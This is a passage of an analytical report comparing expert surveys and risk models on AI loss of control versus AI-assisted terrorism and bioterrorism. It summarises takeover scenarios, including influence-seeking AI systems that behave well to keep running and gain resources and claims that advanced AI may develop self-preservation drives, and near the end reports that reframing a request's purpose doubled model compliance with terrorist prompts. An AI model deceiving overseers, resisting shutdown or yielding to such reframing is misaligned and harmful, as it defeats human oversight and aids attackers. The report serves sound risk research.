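The 42 people who took the optional cybersecurity section, mostly specialists, answered a narrower question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48 percent, said it depends entirely on how people build the system. That answer is more useful to a government than the 33 percent figure, because engineers and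 regulators can change how systems are built.

In the press release, Tkeshelashvili says that the summer's AI security incidents would surely have influenced the results. Companies began disclosing them six days after the survey closed, although the researchers write in their conclusion that the fieldwork coincided with "the most serious AI incidents on record".

### Ten million deaths

Practitioners considered mass death far less likely than losing control, even though the question about mass death covered a longer period. If mostly the same people answered both questions, about six in ten must have given a probability of at least 10 percent for losing control but not for mass death.

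A practitioner might put the chance of losing control at 33 percent and the chance of 10 million deaths at 3 percent, which is within the range the report gives for most respondents. Even if loss of control caused every such catastrophe, this person would expect at most one loss of control in eleven to kill that many people.

The catastrophe question can't show which danger is worse, because it doesn't separate causes. An epidemic that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help might count as "AI-caused", and so might an attack by an AI system that nobody controls. Respondents who gave 10 percent could have been thinking of either.

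The institute also asked respondents how high a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a figure.

The researchers then compared each person's limit with their estimate of the risk. In the survey's most quoted result, 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they would accept. The press release describes this group as "a majority of national security experts". The group consists of 34 of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, and is less than a third of the full sample.

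The words "at or above" also cover two different groups. Of the 56 respondents, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range, and 22 put it in a lower one. For the nine, the risk may still be below their limit, because someone who estimated it at 1 percent and would accept 4 percent could have chosen the same range for both answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their discussion that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their own limit. But only 45 percent of the 56 put it above their limit, and they were estimating the risk up to 2050.

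These 25 people may still want the United States to stay in the race. Their estimates covered catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, while their limits concerned how much risk they would accept for American leadership. A practitioner who expects the catastrophe to come from a Chinese system could find the risk intolerable and still want the United States to stay ahead. When the institute asked about speed and safety, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent favored safety and 29 percent favored speed.

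### The chemical and biological specialists

Twenty-five people answered the optional section on chemical and biological weapons. The press release describes them all as experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but according to the report, only most were. About 15 percent of the full sample, or some 17 people, listed this field as an area of expertise, so perhaps a third of the 25 came from outside it.

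Thirteen of the 25 said AI favors attackers over defenders with these weapons. Six saw a rough balance, three thought AI favors defenders and three were unsure. The report calls the thirteen a 52 percent majority, but there would have been no majority if one of them had answered differently. The group worried more about biology than chemistry. Sixty-four percent were very or extremely concerned that AI would make it harder to keep weapons makers from using beneficial biological research, and 41 percent said the same of chemistry.

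There was more agreement on timing. A third said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development, and another 37 percent expected it to within two or three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who contributed to the report, said at the launch that she hears much less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This may be because security professionals understand attackers better than biologists do, or because they underestimate how hard the laboratory work is.

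Agreement that a risk is rising shows little about how large it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study, a fivefold rise still left the annual risk at 1.5 percent. The 25 specialists gave no probability of an attack, so nobody can compare their answers with the 33 percent for loss of control.

The practitioners broadly accepted that AI can already help design pathogens. One called this "neat and exciting and scary" but thought it far less important than being able to grow a pathogen, store it and spread it effectively. Others warned against assuming that today's limits will last. They also disagreed about who the main threat is. Some pointed to small non-state groups, for whom AI lowers the barrier to entry, and others to state programs, which already have the scale to turn a pathogen into a weapon. The report doesn't give numbers for each side.

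## How AI researchers rank the scenarios

AI researchers as a whole tend to worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping control. AI safety specialists ranked loss of control above misuse when they were asked in a survey what would cause the end of humanity. The results differ partly because the respondents were different, and partly because one question was about what worries people most and the other was about the likeliest cause of a catastrophe.

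### Five routes to an existential catastrophe

In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and AI governance, and 75 of the 135 they contacted replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity goes extinct or never recovers from a collapse or loss of power. They then divided 100 percent probability among five possible causes and an "other scenarios" option.

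Three of the routes were forms of losing control. The blog essay *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the first as one or a few unexpected superintelligent systems using far-future technology in unpredictable ways. In the second, AI systems that seek influence behave well because doing so keeps them running and puts them in charge of important resources. In the third, which is more gradual, people hand society over to systems that pursue easily measured targets until nobody can correct course. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war that AI had made worse.

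The five routes had similar medians, between 10 and 12.5 percent, and means between 15 and 18 percent. Three of the routes were forms of loss of control, and one was misuse. When the survey team added up each person's answers for the three loss-of-control routes, the median total was 50 percent, at least four times the median for misuse.

The total is higher than the sum of the three medians, which is at most 37.5 percent. This can happen when respondents favor different routes. One might put 45 percent on a sudden takeover and 5 percent on each of the other two routes, while another puts the 45 percent on the gradual route. Both give loss of control 55 percent in total, but most of their individual answers are low.

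Opinions varied widely. Every route had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, and 77 percent of respondents gave 5 percent or less to at least one route. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the option. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The option with the highest median, at 20 percent, was "other scenarios", which covered those the survey hadn't described.

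Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, so these percentages show only how likely they thought each scenario was to be the cause. A researcher who thought AI had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity could give the same answers as one who thought it had a 50 percent chance. Limiting the question to existential catastrophes also favored loss of control, because an engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be one of the worst events in history and still not count.

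The definition also included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, such as a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented. One of the survey's authors later agreed that the instructions should have made this clear.

### Concern about eleven scenarios

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a much larger survey of AI researchers in general, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals responded, and the results appeared in a journal two years later. The survey team asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

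One scenario, close to AI-enabled terrorism, was that AI lets "dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)". Seventy-three percent of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Another was that a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals are "not set right". The paper shows the percentage for this scenario only in a chart, but other figures in the text place it between 30 and 71 percent.

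The chart ranks the scenarios by how much they concerned the researchers. The scenario involving dangerous groups came fifth, the catastrophe from wrongly set goals came seventh, and a slower version, in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the human role in decisions, came tenth. So these researchers were more concerned about misuse than misalignment, although a majority may well have been seriously concerned about both.

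Grace and colleagues note that the answers, like other rankings, don't separate likelihood from severity. The spread of false information drew the most concern, at 86 percent. Few people would consider a fake video worse than an engineered virus, so many respondents were probably thinking about how likely each scenario was, or about what they had already seen happen.

### Extinction from loss of control

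The researchers also estimated the probability of extinction, each answering only one of three versions of the question. The paper reports medians of 5 or 10 percent, and the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or higher shows which version had which median.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Answered 10% or higher | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
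| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The second row describes one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. Yet its median is twice as high, probably because people answer in round numbers. If many say 5 percent and many say 10, a small shift in the answers can move the median from one to the other. The shift here was four percentage points between two random groups, which could easily be due to chance. Naming a specific cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine. A headline about a 10 percent risk of extinction from uncontrollable AI would depend on a very small difference in the answers.

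No version covered extinction caused by terrorists with engineered viruses, so, as in the survey of security practitioners, there is a probability for loss of control but no comparable one for terrorism.

The same survey contains some evidence that researchers doubted one of the steps to a takeover. The team asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

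Wording had far larger effects elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Those two events are nearly the same, and the team could not explain the 69-year gap. If wording can change researchers' answers that much, a modest difference between two differently worded risks isn't strong evidence of how researchers rank them.

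### Criticism of the extinction questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections from researchers who had received the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

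Others pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received funding from groups connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

Katja Grace, the lead author, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She did not think this should exclude other questions, but said there should "definitely" be at least one survey about it. She answered the charge of bias by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

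Dietterich's objection about assumptions applies to only some of the questions. Every respondent estimated the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at everything, assuming that someone will build them. The median probability of an "extremely bad" result was 5 percent. The three extinction questions did not include that assumption, and the answers were about the same.

The survey's data partly address a concern raised by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that busy senior people ignore such invitations. Only 15 percent of those invited took part, and authors with more than a thousand citations were less likely to reply. But 59 percent of the highly cited authors who did reply gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main conferences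 on AI ethics, and the data can't show how including researchers from those conferences would have changed the results.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis, and this criticism is harder to answer. The team did not ask them to justify their figures, and estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes. Estimates made in a minute or two are weak evidence of how likely extinction is, though they are good evidence that researchers take the possibility seriously.

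### One worry in the researchers' own words

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They tried to avoid steering their own respondents. In June and July 2024 they surveyed people who had posted AI papers to an online archive, and kept 4,260 responses for analysis. 3,718 people wrote an answer to one of the questions, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

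The team read the answers and sorted them into about fifty categories. These are the ones closest to misuse and loss of control.

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control | 4.0% |
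| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Human in the loop | Lack of human oversight of AI decisions | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

The study's best-known result is that only 3 percent of AI researchers worry most about existential risk. But as in the 2021 survey, fears of losing control are spread over several entries. The last four rows add up to 10.3 percent, roughly the same as malicious use alone. The true total may be lower, because the team could give one answer up to three codes. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

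The categories for harmful use are even less clear. "Misuse" is defined as incorrect or inappropriate use, which would include an honest mistake, but its sample answer is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which another coder might have classed as malicious use. The sample answer for malicious use mentions armed forces and profit-hungry corporations as well as bad actors. Karanam says that few respondents described a specific use, so it was often unclear who they thought would do the harm and whether it would be deliberate. We therefore can't tell how many of the 10.6 percent had terrorists in mind.

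Even with perfect categories, a "most worried about" answer doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks a harm is. A hundred researchers might all think AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to spread false information. Existential risk would score zero if they named the harm they thought most likely and 100 percent if they named the one with the worst consequences, even though their probability estimates would be the same in both cases.

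The 3 percent figure is therefore compatible with the 5 percent median in the AI Impacts survey, and the figures for malicious use and existential risk don't show that researchers think malicious use is three times as likely.

The answers do show which worries come to mind first when nobody supplies a list. That is good evidence against the idea that AI researchers are mostly preoccupied with extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The survey doesn't support that recommendation, because a government could reasonably spend money to prevent a disaster with a 5 percent chance of happening, even if it were nobody's first worry.

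### Open and closed questions

The format of a survey question can affect how worried respondents appear more than the choice of risk does. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents could rate all eleven scenarios as extremely concerning, and 73 percent expressed at least substantial concern about dangerous groups with powerful tools. On the MIT panel, where experts could choose only three of 24 risks, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks. In the London survey, where people named one worry without being given a list, 10.6 percent wrote about malicious use.

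The AI Impacts and London surveys had different respondents and covered slightly different dangers. But both drew on researchers who had recently published AI papers, and they were conducted within nine months of each other. Such researchers are unlikely to have lost most of their fear of misuse in that time, so most of the drop probably comes from the difference in format.

A closed list reminds people of dangers they wouldn't have thought of, and may persuade them that a danger is serious because it is on the list. An open question avoids this, but it favors whatever has been in the news, and someone has to interpret the answers. The London team tried sorting them with topic-modeling software, which didn't help, and then relied on its own judgment. A ranking is more trustworthy when both formats produce it. Harmful use ranked ahead of misalignment in both, though in the open survey its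 lead depends on how many of the smaller categories count as fears of losing control.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. The organizers of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees beforehand, all of them leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, compared with the 5 or 10 percent that published AI researchers gave in 2023. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Superforecasters, who are not selected for their interest in AI, have given much lower figures than either group.

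The organizers didn't break the 25 percent down by cause, and the question didn't mention AI. One respondent attributed most of their own figure to the indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilization had collapsed.

Attendees came closest to ranking the scenarios when they rated whether people working on existential risks should put more or less effort into each danger, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward less.

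Safety leaders were judging where extra effort would help, so the negative score doesn't mean they think misaligned AI is harmless. Even the largest danger can be the least in need of more effort if it already gets most of a community's attention. One respondent used the same reasoning to argue that the community should put less effort into AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies were the most likely to deal with it. The high score for human takeover can't settle our comparison either, because takeover is a form of misuse but the people responsible would be rulers or conspirators rather than terrorists.

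As on the MIT panel, specialists may be especially worried about their own field. One critic of the survey argued that the organizers had invited people who already shared a particular set of views and had promoted essays on human takeover before the meeting. An organizer agreed that the essays might have influenced some answers, but thought many attendees had probably responded before reading them.

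Selection can also make loss of control rank higher. In the London survey, 5 percent of researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. Of the second group, 10 percent were most worried about hype. A sample with more skeptics would have ranked loss of control even lower.

### Familiarity and concern

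Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind this split. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. People in the other saw it as an agent that might resist control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation.

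How researchers rank the two scenarios could easily depend on whether they think AI can become an agent with goals of its own. If AI is only ever a tool, a catastrophe requires a person to misuse it or make a terrible mistake, but an agent might cause one without anyone intending harm. Two researchers could therefore agree completely about terrorists and still rank the dangers in opposite orders.

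Field also tested respondents' familiarity with ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to the paper's results, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract contradicts this, saying that just 21 percent had heard of it. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

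Field thinks people who don't know the arguments underestimate the risk, and he recommends that safety advocates start by explaining the basic concepts. But concern about the risk could instead be what leads people to learn the arguments. People who already fear losing control of AI may be more likely to read about instrumental convergence than people who find the idea far-fetched. In that case, teaching skeptics the concepts wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

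We can't tell from this sample which is right. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, with which Field was also affiliated. They would have learned the vocabulary and met other worried people in the same place. They were also less familiar than other respondents with some standard machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could argue that they don't know enough about how current systems work.

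The AI Impacts survey found a similar pattern, but two tables in its appendix may contradict each other. In one, Grace and colleagues report that 71 percent of respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little about them. The other gives a median of 5 percent for both those who had thought more and those who had thought less. If the tables describe the same groups, they can't both be right, because a group in which 71 percent answered above 10 percent must have a median above 10 percent.

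The gap is smaller on the extinction questions, with a median of 9 percent among those who had thought more about the subject and 5 percent among those who had thought less. The survey team offers two explanations, that thinking about a subject improves people's predictions and that worried people think about it more.

### Support for slowing down

Researchers may have become more worried since these surveys. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of researchers chose slower progress when AI Impacts asked what speed would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differ, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

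Support for a slowdown doesn't show which danger people have in mind. Fear that the next model will help terrorists make a virus is as much a reason to want a slowdown as fear that nobody will be able to switch the model off.

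## Estimating the risk of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack

The surveys of officials and AI researchers produced no estimate of the probability of an AI-assisted terrorist attack. Biosecurity researchers have produced a few estimates, mostly for human-caused epidemics. Their central estimates range from about 0.1 to 1.5 percent a year, depending largely on how much they assume AI helps.

### The steps of an attack

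A mass-casualty attack requires people capable of it, and one of them has to decide to try. The attempt then has to succeed and kill many people. Researchers can estimate the risk by putting a number on each step and multiplying. AI could change any of these numbers, because a chatbot might teach a skill, push someone toward violence, improve a plan or help make the weapon deadlier.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI governance research group, multiplies six numbers to estimate the risk of individuals or very small groups releasing an engineered virus. The first is how many people have the education and money to attempt it. The next three are the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could manage the rest of the attack without being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. The fifth is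 the chance, which Righetti puts at 20 percent, that a release grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. The last is the number of deaths in such an epidemic, which he puts at 2.5 million.

The table shows the first four numbers for three groups of people. Where two figures appear, the second assumes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make the virus, and that security experts rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

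| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Could manage the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

For the PhDs, 20 percent of 150,000 is 30,000, and 67 percent of that is about 20,000 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million people, that gives a 0.6 percent chance of an attack each year. The other two groups add about 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the total by the 20 percent chance of an epidemic gives 0.16 percent a year. Righetti gets 0.15 percent from a computer simulation that uses a range for each number instead of a single value.

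With AI's help, the same multiplication gives about 1.1 percent, and the simulation gives 1.05 percent. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, but graduates account for 60 percent with it, because there are more than a hundred times as many graduates as PhDs. In this model, AI adds much more risk by teaching amateurs than by assisting experts.

Part of the increase comes from an assumption about motives. Righetti reasons that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances, and so doubles the rate for everyone except the PhDs. Without the doubling, the result would be about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1.

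The number of deaths matters as well as the chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimates that if AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only from 1.05 to 1.3 percent. Expected deaths, the average per year over many imagined years, would rise from 14,000 to 52,000. A forecast of only the chance that an epidemic passes some threshold would reflect little of this increase in expected deaths.

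Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that lack of ability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motive. In an estimate that multiplies ability by willingness, doubling either one doubles the risk, regardless of which is smaller. AI's effect on the risk therefore depends on how much it could raise each one, and it probably has more room to spread skills than to make people willing to kill. Increases in the two also compound. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million, but exceed 100,000 if both rise.

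### Who would try

Willingness is among the hardest of the six numbers to estimate. Righetti looked for past terrorists who might have chosen a contagious disease if they had been able to make one, and derived a rate of 0.01 per million graduates a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested 0.1. When forecasters estimated the rate for graduates directly, their answers ran from below 0.01 to 100 per million. Righetti thought some of these were implausibly high and settled on 0.03, with a plausible range of 0.003 to 0.3.

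Public records probably miss some attempts, because police don't always publicize the plots they stop. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him they believed more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record understates the rate of intended use by a factor of about thirty.

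The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and finds no case of terrorists successfully using an infectious pathogen. The deadliest terrorist attack on record, on September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft.

Even well-resourced groups have struggled with these weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had many scientists and engineers, but CSIS credits it with only limited success in making biological weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s, but *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) says it has yet to show a serious operational capability. The FBI's suspect in the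 2001 anthrax letters that killed five Americans was an anthrax researcher, which fits Righetti's assumption that trained people are the most likely to attempt an attack.

Most terrorists also have reason to avoid using a contagious disease. It could kill their own supporters, and al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both directed their scientists toward weapons that don't spread from person to person. CSIS sees more danger in cults and in nihilistic individuals who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose. Such people are rare, and the behavior of ordinary terrorist groups is a poor guide to what these people would do with better tools.

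Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1 percent without AI's help and 0.6 percent with it, somewhat below Righetti's figures. They had read a draft of the paper first, which may have pulled their estimates toward the paper's. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same number that didn't overlap. The group's typical range spanned a factor of about a hundred for the yearly chance and about a thousand for expected deaths.

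### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert forecast was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists. That was one of thirteen hypothetical AI abilities in the study, and several others raised the forecast by about as much. Of the experts, 59 percent knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent had a doctorate.

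Both figures cover more than terrorism. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in a follow-up study that "human-caused" includes accidental releases, such as a laboratory leak, as well as deliberate ones. A disease released by a state would also count. Righetti's 0.15 percent for lone attackers is about half of the experts' 0.3 percent, which would leave the other half for accidents, states and larger terrorist groups. This division is rough because the two estimates come from different people and use different death tolls.

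They are also not independent, because Righetti co-authored *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* and used its survey when choosing numbers for the model.

The institute describes the superforecasters' risk estimates as similar to the experts'. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most participants thought no model would match top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey, and newer models score well above that level. The institute considers it likely that AI has also met a second benchmark, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

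AI has now met the condition, but the risk may be lower than the 1.5 percent that experts forecast for that case. They gave that figure when they considered the condition unlikely. Their overall forecast of 0.3 percent already allowed for the possibility that AI would meet it. Anyone who gave exactly these two answers can't have thought there was more than a one-in-five chance of AI meeting the condition in time, because a fifth of 1.5 percent is already 0.3 percent. Such a person might have taken early success on the test as a sign that AI was advancing much faster in every respect. Without such broad progress, the test result may be less alarming.

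The follow-up study supports this reading. After August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists on the test, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk in 2028. Their median estimate was still 0.3 percent, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. They may not have known about o3's result, or they may have doubted that an AI that does well on a test would be much use to an attacker. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent.

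### A trial with novices

The follow-up centered on an experiment in which the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three core biology tasks. Some had only the internet, and the others also had several AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Only 6.6 percent of the internet group completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of the group with AI.

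The forecasters had expected AI to help much more. The table shows their median predictions for each group, in percent.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| Virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their error is a reason to be cautious about relying on specialists to estimate what amateurs can do, which is the estimate that matters most in Righetti's model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report that discusses whether AI could stand in for human experts, notes that groups of human experts disagree so much that even the human baseline is uncertain.

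The trial doesn't show that AI is useless to novices. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded in one and four in the other, which is too few to rule out that AI doubles the success rate. The trial also used models that are now more than a year old.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also estimated that the median would rise to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in novices' success rate to raise the risk by much less than fivefold. One good reason is that novices' skill does not affect the risk of a laboratory leak or a state weapons program.

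### What safeguards might achieve

The experts in the 2025 study also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate rose to 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these figures, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

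That scenario also required the most advanced models to stay proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them. Many capable models are already public. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on one sharing site in May 2026, and a company can't recall a model that people have copied. Screening doesn't depend on controlling the models, so it may be the more durable of the two measures, although forecasts of its effect have to account for attackers adapting to defences.

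### Probabilities in words

Some researchers think the evidence is too thin for percentages. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts between smaller powers will make catastrophic terrorism worse as AI advances. They break expected harm into the rate of attempts, the chance of success and the severity of a successful attack, and judge how likely each is to rise using standard phrases from British intelligence assessments.

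Each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. "Realistic possibility" means a little less than an even chance, and "likely or probable" means a little more. A separate rating shows how much evidence supports each judgment about the future.

| How terrorists might benefit | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills learned in war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
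| AI help with planning | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more of these conflicts would be "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. All the grades assume that armed groups get access to sufficiently capable AI, and the paper doesn't forecast when they will.

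The evidence for the first row is about the spread of human skills. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the attacks had multiplied before this reported enlistment, and that no one has yet seen AI capabilities spread in this way.

The grades give the probability of an increase but not its size. An increase rated "highly likely" could be one percent or tenfold. A change with an 85 percent chance of making attacks 1 percent more successful would earn a higher grade than one with a 45 percent chance of making them ten times as deadly, but the second would add hundreds of times as much expected harm. Kempkey and colleagues warn readers not to infer that the effects are large.

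Grades also can't be multiplied like Righetti's numbers or compared with the experts' 0.3 percent. Their advantage is that they don't make a guess look like a measurement. Righetti's 0.03 attempts per million looks exact but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Still, a reader can change that number and see how the result changes, which is impossible with "realistic possibility". A rough number with a wide range is more useful for comparing terrorism with another danger. Kempkey and colleagues considered the links between these conflicts and loss of control too speculative to break down even in this way.

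### What terrorists do with AI now

So far, terrorists have mainly used AI to communicate. CSIS reports that the Islamic State's branch in Khorasan, a region centered on Afghanistan, has held AI training courses for its propagandists since 2023. After the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, the branch produced news bulletins with fake presenters. At least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered a guide to radicalizing recruits with chatbots.

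A chatbot can also encourage someone who is already considering violence. Glazzard and colleagues describe Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 after talking with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. But they find no evidence yet that terrorist groups can automate radicalization, which usually depends on personal relationships.

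Using AI to plan an attack is closer to the danger the forecasters had in mind. A bomb-making manual can't answer questions, and a human mentor who can might be an informer. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI offers a mentor's flexibility without that risk. They cite several attacks in 2025 whose perpetrators used AI while planning, including the bombing of a Palm Springs clinic, but find limited evidence that AI made the attacks more effective.

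Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from a London nonprofit, reports over 30 publicly known incidents in which people planning terrorism or other mass violence got practical help from AI. The organization links these incidents to more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers would presumably have killed without AI, so it may not have caused all of these deaths. Even if it did, the toll would be less than a thousandth of the 100,000 deaths in the epidemic forecasts.

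In July 2026 the same organization published a test of how readily AI models help terrorists. It sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models and judged that about a third of the responses gave useful help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. Changing only the stated purpose of a request could more than double the compliance rate. Two public models with their safety controls removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

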